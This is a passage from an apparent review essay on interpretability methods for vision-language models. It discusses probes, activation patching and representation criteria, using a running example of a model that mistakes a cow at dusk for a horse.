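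Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, gave early evidence on where a VLM keeps information about an object. They collected 4,318 photographs, each containing a small object that covered 2–4% of the picture, and replaced some of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA 1.5 with an average token. When they replaced the tokens over the object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in all, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had named it, and 87% of the correct answers to questions about objects became wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens removed the object from only 2% of the descriptions and made none of the correct answers wrong. Replacing only the object's own tokens, about 13, removed the object from a third of the descriptions and made a third of the correct answers wrong, so the neighbouring tokens evidently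 carry part of the information.

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 170 photographs of larger objects. In the best layer for each photograph, usually about layer 26 of 33, an average of 23.7% of the tokens over the object had its class as their top word. Some tokens gave finer detail, such as the beginning of "diamond" over a patterned sweater. Image tokens therefore become more like words for what they cover as they pass through the decoder, although most never have the class word on top. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average share of tokens with the class word on top was only 6.5%.

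For the replacement experiments, Neo and colleagues kept only photographs in which LLaVA identified the object correctly, since they needed an identification to disrupt. But this means the model's word for the object matched the actual object in every photograph.

### Why correct answers cannot separate the object from the answer

Suppose a researcher trains one probe on a model's hidden states to predict which animal a photograph shows, and another to predict what the model will call it. The two probes' labels differ only for photographs the model misidentifies. If the model names every animal correctly, the probes end up with the same weights and the same score, so the results can't show whether the hidden states encode the animal's identity or the model's answer.

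Adding a few misidentified images to a large set of correctly identified ones barely helps separate the object from the answer. In an invented example, a model names 1,000 cows and 1,000 horses correctly and calls another 200 cows horses. If the state carries only the model's answer, a probe for the true animal can still be right about 2,000 of the 2,200 photographs, or 91%, while being wrong about all 200 misidentified cows.

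Something similar may have happened in *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026), which trained probes to predict the answer to multiple-choice questions about images. The probe on the state from which the baseline model produces its answer scored 69.1%, and the model's own accuracy on a test of visual search was 70.2%. The probe also scored slightly below the model in four other versions of the model. Probes that detected only the model's own choice, with no separate information about the correct answer, would get roughly these scores.

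A better design compares groups that differ in only one respect. The *kind probe* must distinguish the 200 cows the model called horses from 200 horses it called horses, so only the animal differs. The *answer probe* must distinguish the same 200 cows from 200 cows the model called cows, so only the answer differs. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tests. The table shows how well each probe would do on animals it had not seen in training if the hidden state encoded one piece of information perfectly and nothing else. For now, assume that the misidentified cows stand at dusk and the others in daylight.

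| What the state carries | Kind probe | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|
| The kind cow | 100% | 50% |
| The kind horse | 50% | 100% |
| "Horse or cow at dusk" | 50% | 100% |
| An appearance that horses share with these 200 cows | 50% | 100% |
| The word "horse" | 50% | 100% |
| The expected answer, if only the scenes called "horse" suggest one | 50% | 100% |
| A broader kind, large hoofed animal | 50% | 50% |
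| This particular animal | 50% | 50% |

The design is good at detecting the kind "cow", but five of the eight candidates predict the same result. Further photographs and questions can separate some of those five. If the researcher asks "Is this animal standing?" and the state still favours "horse" when the model is about to reply "yes", the state represents more than the next word. A photograph of an empty paddock could test for the expected answer, and one of a wooden cut-out of a horse could test for the outline.

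No probe can distinguish "horse" from "horse or cow at dusk" in this set. Under either interpretation, the state is on for the same 400 photographs and off for the other 200, so a probe trained to detect one is identical to a probe trained to detect the other. The interpretations differ only in whether 200 of the 400 states are mistakes, which can't be determined from the model's activity. The researcher could add photographs of cows at dusk that the model names correctly. If the horse state is absent for them, "horse or cow at dusk" no longer fits, but a narrower category, such as "horse or cow at dusk seen from the side", might still fit.

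Real states can carry several pieces of information at once. Suppose the kind probe scores 88% and the answer probe 93%. The state then distinguishes the misidentified cows both from horses and from the cows that the model names correctly, so it carries information about the animal that the answer leaves out. That information may not be the kind "cow", because a direction that tracks horns or a patchy hide would give the same score. Small differences from 50% also mean little, because with 400 photographs a guessing probe's score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

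Researchers can sometimes create conflicting labels without waiting for a model to make mistakes. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired 1,000 questions with unrelated images and gave each pair two labels, the category of the attached image and the category the question called for. It applied probes to the output of the projection network, before the decoder. Across 13 models, the median score was 76.4% for the image's category and 6.4% for the question's, where chance is 5%. The low score is expected, since a projection network normally has no access to the question. It mainly confirms that the probes did not detect a category that was absent.

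### Ruling out cheaper ways to a high score

The misidentified cows in the example are also in darker photographs than the cows in daylight. An answer probe could score 100% by detecting brightness, even if the hidden states contained no information about the answer. This problem is probably common, because the photographs models get wrong tend to be dim, cluttered or oddly framed. Researchers should therefore match each misidentified cow with a correctly named cow, and with a horse, of similar brightness, size and clutter.

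*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) accounts for difficulty by evaluating its probes separately on problems with 4, 6 and 8 candidate items, with 400 problems for each number. The models had to select the right items, and their success rates varied widely with the number of candidates. The probes identified the items in the correct solution better than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but the paper does not conclude that the model had already solved the problem internally. That caution seems right.

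When matching is impractical, a researcher can measure how much a probe gains from the unwanted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for text. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by identifying the position alone. The control was a second probe trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so it could learn only how often each position succeeded.

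The score was the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone doesn't explain their scores. For the cows, one could shuffle the labels "called horse" and "called cow" among photographs of equal brightness. Brightness then wouldn't explain any advantage the real probe had over the shuffled one.

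A probe can also score highly by memorising, especially with 5,122 weights and a few hundred photographs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check for this. In a *control task*, every word type gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that reached similar accuracy. An equivalent control task for animals would give each individual cow or horse a random label, the same in all its photographs.

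Testing the probe on new objects protects more directly against memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how language models count the letters in words, keeps every test word out of the training set. Memorising words therefore doesn't help the probe, and the paper argues that control tasks no longer apply. With photographs, neither the same animal nor the same field should appear in both the training and test sets. If a field appears in both, the probe may learn to associate a certain barn with cows.

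Researchers have also criticised selectivity as a standard for choosing probes. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that it favours probes that are bad at memorising, even when a more complex probe reads the real property more accurately. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. Its method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, but this and two other methods did much worse when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model, so the states must have contributed to the success. Low selectivity is a reason to investigate a probe further, but it doesn't prove that the probe's score on the real task is misleading.

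Comparison with the image encoder helps to find where a distinction disappears. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* follows this plan for diagrams: *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trains the same kind of linear probe on the encoder, on the decoder's image tokens and on its text tokens. The comparison has a useful mathematical limit. Let $K$ be the kind of animal, $V$ everything the encoder passes on, $Q$ the question and $S$ a state in the decoder. The decoder computes $S$ from $V$ and $Q$ alone, so

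$$I(K;S) \le I(K;V,Q)$$

The decoder cannot contain more information about the animal than the encoder and the question supply. If a linear probe scores 70% on the encoder's output and 90% halfway through the decoder, the decoder has made existing information easier for the probe to read. If the score falls from 90% at the encoder to 55% at the final prompt token, the model has either lost the distinction on the way or put it in a form the probe can't read.

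### When the probe might do the work itself

The clearest early use of paired probes on a model's mistakes comes from arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had the language model Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers whose sums were below 1,000. The model got only about 1% wrong, and almost every error affected the first digit. They selected 800 sums, about half of which the model had answered incorrectly, and saved the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit.

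They used four probe designs. The simplest multiplied the state by one list of weights and rounded the result to a digit. It failed at every layer, which is understandable because the states for the different digits lay roughly in a circle, and position along a single direction can't give the order of points around a circle. The second, a circular probe, used two lists of weights to project the state onto a plane and read the digit from the angle. The third had separate weights for each digit, like the linear probe above, and the fourth was a small neural network. These last three predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy in the last few layers, and the correct digit with over 90%.

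Sun and colleagues give no separate score for the sums the model got wrong, but these make up half the set, so we can estimate it roughly. A probe that read only the model's answer would score 50% overall. To exceed 90%, a probe must identify the correct digit for more than about 80% of the wrong sums, even if it is perfect on the rest. The states therefore contained considerable information about the correct digit when the model was about to write a different one.

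But the state at the equals sign might contain only the two numbers being added, and the probe could have learned to add them even if the model never computed the sum. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks on the states at layer 5. These networks recovered the individual digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy, yet probes could not predict the correct sum until much later layers. If having the digits were enough for a probe to do the addition, probes should have predicted the sum at layer 5 as well.

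The test makes it unlikely that the probe did the whole sum, but the probe may still have done part of it. At a late layer, the model may have combined the numbers far enough to leave only an easy step that a probe can learn from 560 training examples. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that the probe refines partial and noisy information about the result. If the model usually errs by exactly one hundred in the same direction, a probe could also read the model's digit, detect the error, and correct it. Testing the probe on errors of different sizes and directions would help to rule out this second explanation.

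A probe for "cow" raises the same doubt. The image tokens may encode horns, a broad muzzle and a hanging belly, and the probe may combine them into "cow" even if the model never does. A researcher could train probes for the parts as well as for "cow". If the parts are readable in the early layers and "cow" only in later ones, the model has probably done most of the combining. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) and *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) have since used probes on VLMs that miscount what a picture shows.

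### When a probe finds nothing

A trained probe can use any direction that predicts the labels, including directions that the VLM ignores. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, replace the trained classifier with a simplified copy of the decoder. The decoder already turns image tokens into answers, and for a fixed question one can approximate this with a straight-line function, as a tangent approximates a curve. The score for a possible answer $t$ is

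$$z_t = e_t^\top J\,(\hat{v} - \hat{v}_0)$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the average of the image tokens over the object, and $\hat{v}_0$ is the same average over a few example images. The matrix $J$ describes how small changes to the image tokens affect a state near the top of the decoder, and $e_t$ is the row of the vocabulary matrix for the answer. To get $J$, de Senneville and colleagues ask the model a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?", compute the effect of small changes for each example, and average the results. Changing the question gives a different probe and requires no new labels.

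The main tests used Qwen3-VL-4B, with photographs of everyday objects and 16 examples for each concept. In a choice between four colours, the simplified decoder scored 72.5%, a conventional linear probe 55.0% and the model itself 90.0%. With so few examples, the conventional probe seems to pick up the object's identity, which is the most prominent information in the image tokens.

For object names, the conventional probe scored 86.8%, the model 82.3% and the simplified decoder 78.7%. De Senneville and colleagues say they aim to match the model's answers, not to build the best detector. That is a good defence of their method for colours, where it agreed with the model 73.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the conventional probe. The defence is weaker for names, where the conventional probe agreed with the model more often, by 81.5% to 75.0%.

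The ranking reverses when the directions are used to change the model's answer. De Senneville and colleagues moved the image tokens along each probe's direction towards a different object name. The model gave the new name in 43.8% of cases with their method and 9.7% with the conventional probe. So the conventional probe told objects apart very accurately using directions that had little effect on what the model called them. A kind probe that detects the cow in a misidentified photograph may likewise rely on a difference that the model hardly uses.

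Probes can miss information that the model uses. De Senneville and colleagues tested 570 attributes with yes/no questions and list the five with the widest gap between the model and the best probe. The model answered at least 93% of the questions correctly on each, while no probe exceeded 67%. For "laughing", the model scored 95.1% and the best probe 65.9%. The information must have been in the image tokens, since the model got it from them. The researchers point out that three of the five attributes concern a person's skin, hair or face, which covers only a few of the tokens. Averaging over the whole person may dilute the signal, and a linear function may also be too simple to extract it.

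These are the five worst of 570 cases, so they don't suggest that probes usually fail this badly. But they show that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, and this problem may be especially common with misidentified animals. If a horn covers one of the 60 image tokens on a cow, averaging the tokens gives it a sixtieth of the weight, while the decoder can attend to that token alone. A researcher who finds nothing in the average should at least try probes on individual tokens before concluding that the model never distinguished the cow from a horse.

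In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) try to allow for both false positives and false negatives from probes. They studied questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Their probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens over the object and checks how highly the correct word, such as "yellow", ranks against the alternatives at each layer. A small classifier then combines the results across layers, and a similar probe checks whether the object itself is detectable.

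Let $\mu$ be the true share of the model's errors in which the image tokens contained enough evidence for the right answer. Let $m$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence. If the probe would find nothing in a fraction $q$ of the cases where the evidence really is absent, those cases alone contribute $q(1-\mu)$ to $m$. Therefore

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{m}{q}$$

Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so Veikherman and colleagues estimate it by making the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object, and counting how often the probe then detects nothing. They set an upper limit in a similar way, by making the object more conspicuous. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the probe detected the evidence in 84.4% of errors, and the lower limit was 77.5%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 70.0% and 61.0%.

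The lower limit depends on what the blurring removes. A probe might predict "yellow" for a taxi from its shape, even if the image tokens don't encode its colour. If the blur also hides the shape, the probe can no longer use that cue, and $q$ comes out too high, which makes the lower limit too high. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result may rest on such cues, and their limits hold only if the altered images give a cautious estimate of the probe's mistakes.

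## Testing whether the model uses what can be read out

De Senneville and colleagues' results show that a probe can rely on directions that hardly affect the model's answer. To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a component of a network represents a property. The component's states must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the states must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation. The paper's examples are language models, but the criteria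 also apply to VLMs.

The test for *information* is whether a probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the hidden state, a probe's expected loss cannot fall below the remaining uncertainty $H(Z \mid h)$. Therefore

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - \text{loss}$$

With equal numbers of cows and horses, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the states carry at least 0.7 bits about the kind of animal.

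To test for *use*, a researcher performs what Harding calls an *ablate* intervention, altering the state so that probes become less certain about the property while their predictions about other properties stay nearly the same. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the state, so Harding requires the change to have this effect on every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. In practice, a researcher would train several probes and check them all. The network uses the information if its output then gets worse "in an expected way", a condition that Harding added in a revised version. Suppose a language model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" would also be a worse output, but it wouldn't show that the model had used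 the difference between singular and plural. Similarly, if a VLM loses the difference between cows and horses, its probabilities for "cow" and "horse" should move closer together when it sees a cow in daylight. If it answers "tractor", the intervention has probably damaged something else.

To test for *misrepresentation*, the researcher takes an input the model got wrong, shifts the state until the probes predict the true label, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves in an expected way. Harding's example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because a state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the state from "verb" to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. For the cow at dusk, the researcher would shift the state from "horse" to "cow" while keeping the probe readings for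 brightness, pose and outline steady. If the answer becomes "cow", the state misrepresented the kind. A state that never distinguishes cows from horses fails the information test, so it does not represent the kind, correctly or incorrectly.

This procedure can in principle separate "horse" from "horse-like outline". If the later layers respond only to the outline, changing the kind while keeping the outline fixed should not change the answer. But the procedure doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because the researcher chooses the property. Someone who tests for "horse or cow at dusk" will find that the state already has the right label and needs no correction. Harding acknowledges that her criteria do little to explain what makes a state's content determinate.

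### Removing one property and damaging another

A popular way to remove information is *iterative null-space projection*. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property, such as the kind of animal in an image, deletes the part of every hidden state that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe works. If the model can then no longer tell cows from horses, it seems natural to conclude that it had been using the deleted information.

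Harding gives two reasons why this doesn't follow. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. More seriously, the deletion can affect other properties, because the directions that encode them may overlap with the deleted one.

Suppose a state has two dimensions and the kind probe reads the direction $w = (1, 0)$. An outline probe reads the direction $u = (0.8, 0.6)$, which overlaps with $w$ because horses usually have horse-like outlines. A photograph with a strong horse-like outline produces the state $2u = (1.6, 1.2)$, which has an outline score of 2. Projecting out $w$ leaves $(0, 1.2)$, which has an outline score of $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72$. A researcher who meant to delete only the kind has also deleted 64% of the outline signal. If the model's answer changes, either loss could be responsible. Some overlap is unavoidable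 when a state encodes more properties than it has dimensions.

One check is to delete an equal number of random directions and compare the damage. This shows whether the chosen directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but a random direction will rarely overlap much with the outline, so the check can't tell the kind from the outline. Harding suggests a more direct remedy, which is to change the state in small steps that reduce

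$$L = L_{CE}\big(p_Z,\, g_Z(h^{(k)})\big) + \sum_{Y \ne Z} \lambda_Y\, L_{CE}\big(g_Y(h^{(0)}),\, g_Y(h^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the original state, $h^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps, and $g_Z$ and $g_Y$ are probes. $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when a probe's predictions are far from the target. The first term moves the kind probe's prediction towards the target label $p_Z$, here "cow". The other terms penalise changes in the predictions of the outline, brightness and pose probes, and $\lambda_Y$ sets the weight of each. This seems a clear improvement on projection, although it protects only the properties the researcher thought to list. Harding also accepts that two properties may be so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, and that it may then be indeterminate which one the state represents.

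### Patching the cow photograph

*Activation patching* needs no probe, because the replacement state comes from another run of the same model. A researcher could brighten the dusk photograph until the model answers "cow". The two images have the same size and show the same animal in the same place, so their image tokens line up. She runs the model on the bright version and saves its hidden states. Then she runs it on the dusk version and replaces the hidden state at a chosen position and layer with the saved one. The later layers compute from the replaced state.

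To measure the effect, she compares the model's scores for the two words before it converts them into probabilities. These scores are called logits:

$$d = \text{logit}(\text{cow}) - \text{logit}(\text{horse}), \qquad \Delta = d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{dusk}}$$

The difference $d$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "cow" to that of "horse". If the model assigns "horse" a probability of 0.55 and "cow" 0.30 for the dusk photograph, then $d = \ln(0.30/0.55) = -0.61$. If $d$ is 1.99 for the bright photograph and 0.69 for the patched run, the patch has raised $d$ by 1.30, half the 2.60 gap between the two photographs. In the patched run, "cow" is twice as probable as "horse".

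Salazar and colleagues found that plain object recognition draws directly on the image tokens, so a sensible place to start patching is the tokens over the animal, in an early or middle layer. Patching the state of the final prompt token instead tests what information has already reached the position where the answer begins.

This patch shows that a state from the bright photograph can correct the answer. It provides much less evidence about what the dusk state contains, because the patch overwrites that state. To test its content, the researcher can patch the dusk state into other runs, such as one on a photograph of a horse at dusk in the same pose, which the model calls "horse", and one on a photograph of a cow in daylight, which it calls "cow". The table gives the results expected if the dusk state carried only one kind of information.

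| What the dusk state represents | Patched into the horse photograph | Patched into the daylight cow photograph | Further evidence for this content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind cow | Shift towards "cow" | Little change | Answers to other questions about the horse also come to fit a cow |
| The kind horse | Little change | Shift towards "horse" | Answers to other questions about the cow also come to fit a horse |
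| "Horse or cow at dusk" | Little change | Shift towards "horse" | Answers to other questions are divided between the two animals |
| An appearance that cows and horses share | Little change | Shift towards "horse" | A state from a horse-shaped cut-out has the same effect |
| The word "horse" | Little change | Shift towards "horse" | No effect when the question calls for a different word |
| The expected answer | Little change | Shift towards "horse" | A state from an empty paddock has the same effect |
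| A broader kind, large hoofed animal | Little change | Little change | The answer changes when the recipient shows a duck |
| This particular animal | Little change | Little change | Only answers about which individual it is change |

The first two patches resemble the kind probe and the answer probe, except that the model's own later layers take the place of the probes. A positive result therefore shows that those layers respond to the difference, which a probe's score cannot show.

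### What a patch carries and what it leaves behind

A patched state carries everything that differs between the two images. The bright photograph shows the horns, but it also differs from the dusk one in its daylight and the colour of the grass. If most of the animals in daytime fields in the training data were cows, brightness alone might raise the score for "cow". The researcher can check this by brightening a photograph of a horse and patching in its states. If those also raise the score for "cow", the first result was probably due to the light.

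Harding raises a deeper objection to using patches to test for misrepresentation. The test should show whether the answer would have been better if the state had represented this animal correctly, but a patch shows only whether it would have been better with the state from another picture. The two are equivalent only if the other state represents its own animal correctly and matches the original in every other respect, which the pictures don't guarantee. A correct answer from the other run makes it more likely that its state represents the animal correctly, but models can give correct answers for bad reasons.

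Replacing the state at one of 300 image tokens, such as the one over the cow's head, also leaves the tokens over the body, the shadow and the area around the head as they were. Neo and colleagues showed that neighbouring tokens carry part of an object's identity, so later layers may still get the old information from the unpatched tokens. A patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state.

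Finally, a late patch can change the answer just because it is close to the output. At the top layer, replacing the final prompt-token state with the one from the bright photograph must reproduce that photograph's answer, whatever the state represents. Earlier patches avoid this problem but are harder to interpret, because more computation follows them. Backup mechanisms may cancel the effect, or an unusual combination of states may cause odd behaviour that grows from layer to layer. Harding suggests using a vocabulary readout to follow the change through the layers, with each layer's prediction as an intermediate result.

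### Image pairs that differ in one element

Early patching work on VLMs added random noise to the image's vectors, which avoided the need for a matched picture. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from language models that noise can produce illusory results because it gives a network vectors unlike those it normally handles. The paper's method, NOTICE, instead pairs photographs whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Other pairs differ in an object's condition or a person's facial expression. Each question includes two possible answers, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

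Golovanevsky and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP. BLIP passes image information to the words through separate *cross-attention* layers rather than processing image tokens and words together in one decoder. They ran each model on one picture of a pair, replaced the states at a word of the prompt with those from a run on the other picture, and measured how much the difference between the two answers' logits changed.

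The type of corruption changed the conclusions. With noise, only the last of the small networks that work on single positions seemed to matter, but with matched pairs, the early and middle ones did. Golovanevsky and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the pairs, partly because other research also finds that middle layers are important. That is reasonable but somewhat circular, and a stronger test would use a network whose workings are already known. They also used an image generator to repaint one part of a photograph, which gave similar results in BLIP. The same technique could put a horse in the dusk field while keeping the fence and sky, though generators sometimes add errors of their own, such as extra fingers.

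The patching then went down to single *attention heads*, the parallel units within a layer that each move information between positions in their own way. Golovanevsky and colleagues call a head "universal" if patching it had an effect at least two standard deviations above the average across the tasks. BLIP has three such heads:

- A head in layer 3 links a word to the part of the picture it describes. For facial expressions, it connected "anger" with the area around the mouth, although no word in the picture's label mentions a mouth.
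- A head in layer 5 mostly does the opposite and attends away from the object.
- A head in layer 0 reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise receive extremely high attention, and spreads it evenly over the others.

LLaVA has seven heads that matter both when the picture changes and when the text changes. All seven have the same function as BLIP's layer 0 head, and none singles out the object. So for LLaVA, a map of where an important head attends would be a poor guide to which object the answer is about.

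The patches show that these heads affect the answer. The descriptions of what the heads do rest on inspecting attention maps, which is weaker evidence, as Golovanevsky and colleagues partly acknowledge. The design also limits what the experiment can show about the cow. The puppy and the goat come from different photographs, so their backgrounds may differ. The researchers argue that image encoders cope well with such variation, but Kim and colleagues found that background tokens contribute to the answer. And "goat" is the right answer for the goat photograph, so the patches move a model between two pictures with different correct answers rather than correcting a misidentification.

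### Correcting wrong answers with states from right ones

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (October 2026) does start from errors, but these occur when the model combines facts it has read correctly. Dai, Wang and Xie gave VLMs a grid of cards, each showing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible partners. The model had to choose a set, usually of three items, that stayed within budget and met all the other conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every card correctly in 90.5% of the eight-card problems but solved only 5.75% of them.

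The paper's two linear probes take the final prompt-token state as input. The *membership probe* predicts whether a given item belongs to the correct set, and the *correctness probe* predicts whether the model is about to answer correctly. With eight cards, the membership probe's AUROC (0.5 is chance) was between 0.685 and 0.729 in four models, and the correctness probe's was between 0.521 and 0.611.

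For the patching, the researchers made one card outside the solution tempting by making it cheap, light and the right colour. It remained incompatible with the other items, so the correct set stayed the same. They kept pairs in which the model solved the original problem and failed the altered one. They then replaced the failed run's states with states from either the original problem (a *matched* donor) or an unrelated, unaltered problem (a *mismatched* donor). Subtracting the success rate with mismatched donors from the rate with matched donors removes any benefit that comes from replacing states in general.

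The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 99 pairs with four cards, when the patch covered every position in the prompt.

| Patched layer | Correct with matched donor | Correct with mismatched donor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 0% |
| 27, about three quarters of the way up | 3% | 2% |

The matched donor still corrected 88% of the errors at layer 24, so the answer could change even two thirds of the way through the model. This result is more informative than the high figure at layer 0, which is unsurprising because replacing every state that early is close to showing the model the original picture.

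The patch at layer 27 fails, although late patches usually change the answer easily. This is probably because the model writes its answer as a list of several tokens, while the patch replaces only states in the prompt. By the time the model reaches the item names, the new tokens already carry information from the unpatched prompt states in the layers below. With the question "What animal is this?", a late patch would succeed almost automatically, because the final prompt-token state produces the first word of the answer.

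The same experiment shows that a partial patch can mislead. At layer 24, replacing only the image tokens gave the matched donor an advantage of 37 percentage points, and replacing only the other tokens gave 36. Replacing both gave 88, more than their sum. Someone who patched only one group would have concluded that its role was modest, even though much of the information was available from either group or needed both.

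Dai, Wang and Xie don't conclude from the probes that the model represents a solution internally, partly because a probe may detect information the model doesn't use. Separate predictions about each item also may not form a valid set. For example, items A, B and C might each look likely to belong but together exceed the budget. A simpler possibility is that the membership probe partly detects low cost, since cheap items fit more budgets. The patches don't show whether the failed run contained the solution, because the states that corrected the answer came from a run in which the model had succeeded. They do show that the later layers could produce the right answer when given those states.

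The same caution applies to the cow example. If substituting states from the bright photograph changes the model's answer from "horse" to "cow", the later layers work properly when they get clear evidence of a cow. The states from the dusk photograph may or may not have contained that evidence.

### Misrepresentation as a near miss

Harding's test assumes the researcher already knows which property a state is supposed to represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, try to derive the property from the algorithm the network carries out. Their example is a task with two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

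A network *implements* the algorithm if there is a translation between them that survives interventions:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L$ is the network and $H$ the algorithm. On the left side, we apply an intervention $i$ to the network, run it, and use $\tau$ to translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right side, we make the corresponding change $\omega(i)$ to the algorithm and run it. The two results must agree. If patching a group of hidden units always has the same effect as switching the algorithm's second comparison from "different" to "same", then those units stand for that comparison.

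Suppose a network nearly implements the algorithm, but one pair of different faces puts it into the state that normally stands for "same", and it gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues say it is natural to describe this state as misrepresenting the faces as the same. The cow example fits this account well. A simple algorithm for a VLM would determine the kind of animal and then use it to answer questions. The dusk photograph puts the model into the state that normally stands for "horse", and the later layers use that state as they would for a photograph of a horse.

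But a rival algorithm can always be built that treats the error as correct. In the earlier invented example of 480 horses, 500 cows in daylight and 20 cows at dusk, the simple algorithm matches the model on 980 photographs. A second algorithm, whose internal variable means "horse or cow at dusk", matches the model on all 1,000 and contains no misrepresentation. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues admit that misrepresentation seems to require a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits less well.

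They offer two possible reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the simple algorithm an ideal for the network. Or simpler algorithms may generally predict better what a network does with new inputs. The second reason works best for isolated errors. If a model calls one cow a horse because of an odd shadow, adding an exception for that photograph doesn't help predict its other answers. But if it calls every cow at dusk a horse, an algorithm with an exception for dusk predicts its answer to the next dusk photograph correctly, and the simple one doesn't. By that standard, the model's consistent error would no longer count as a mistake, which is hard to accept. The first reason avoids this result, and a researcher could test it by showing the model a brighter picture of the same animal and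 checking whether it stops answering "horse".

The choice of translation also matters, because Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if translations can be arbitrarily complicated. Even so, Geiger and colleagues regard implementation as a useful minimal notion, but they think a good explanation should also predict behaviour beyond the cases it was built on. So a researcher who finds a "horse" variable using only the question "What animal is this?" should check whether it also explains the model's answers to other questions.

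### Asking what else the animal is like

Follow-up questions would be one way to test whether the model uses what can be read out. This proposed test extends Harding's idea that a researcher can move a state towards a chosen label and compare the results with what rival explanations predict. The researcher would ask the model about things that differ between cows and horses, and check whether its answers are based on a cow or a horse.

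| Question | Answer for a cow | Answer for a horse | Visible in a clear photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sound does this animal make? | Moo | Neigh | No |
| What is its young called? | Calf | Foal | No |
| Does it chew the cud? | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Are its hooves split? | Yes | No | Yes |

The questions need to have different answers for the two animals. "What does it eat?" doesn't distinguish them because both eat grass, so a question about diet has to cover something like chewing the cud. Questions about the animal's sound and its young are the most informative, since the answers aren't visible in the image and the model has to infer them from how it has classified the animal. A model could answer a question about the hooves correctly from the image while still treating the animal as a horse in every other way.

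Each question needs a separate run. If the model has already written "horse", it may answer "neigh" because of that word rather than the picture. Separate runs also let the researcher test the same image states each time, as long as the image comes before the question.

Suppose the model calls the cow at dusk a horse but says that it moos, has calves and chews the cud. Its image states then support "cow" for these questions, and the fault probably lies in how it arrives at the name. If it instead says that the animal neighs, has foals and doesn't chew the cud, the category "horse" seems to guide all its answers. Copying the image states from the dusk image into a run with a daylight cow would then show whether the answers about sound and young change along with the name.

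The model also needs to know what sounds cows and horses make, so the researcher should first ask it in plain text. The model may favour some answers whatever the picture shows, and questions about other animals would reveal that. Even a clean result would leave more than one interpretation of the internal state possible, since the later layers may infer a horse from its shape. And if the model gives "neigh" 60% and "moo" 40%, the state might represent "horse or cow at dusk", or "horse" with some doubt.

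## States that do not keep two objects or properties apart

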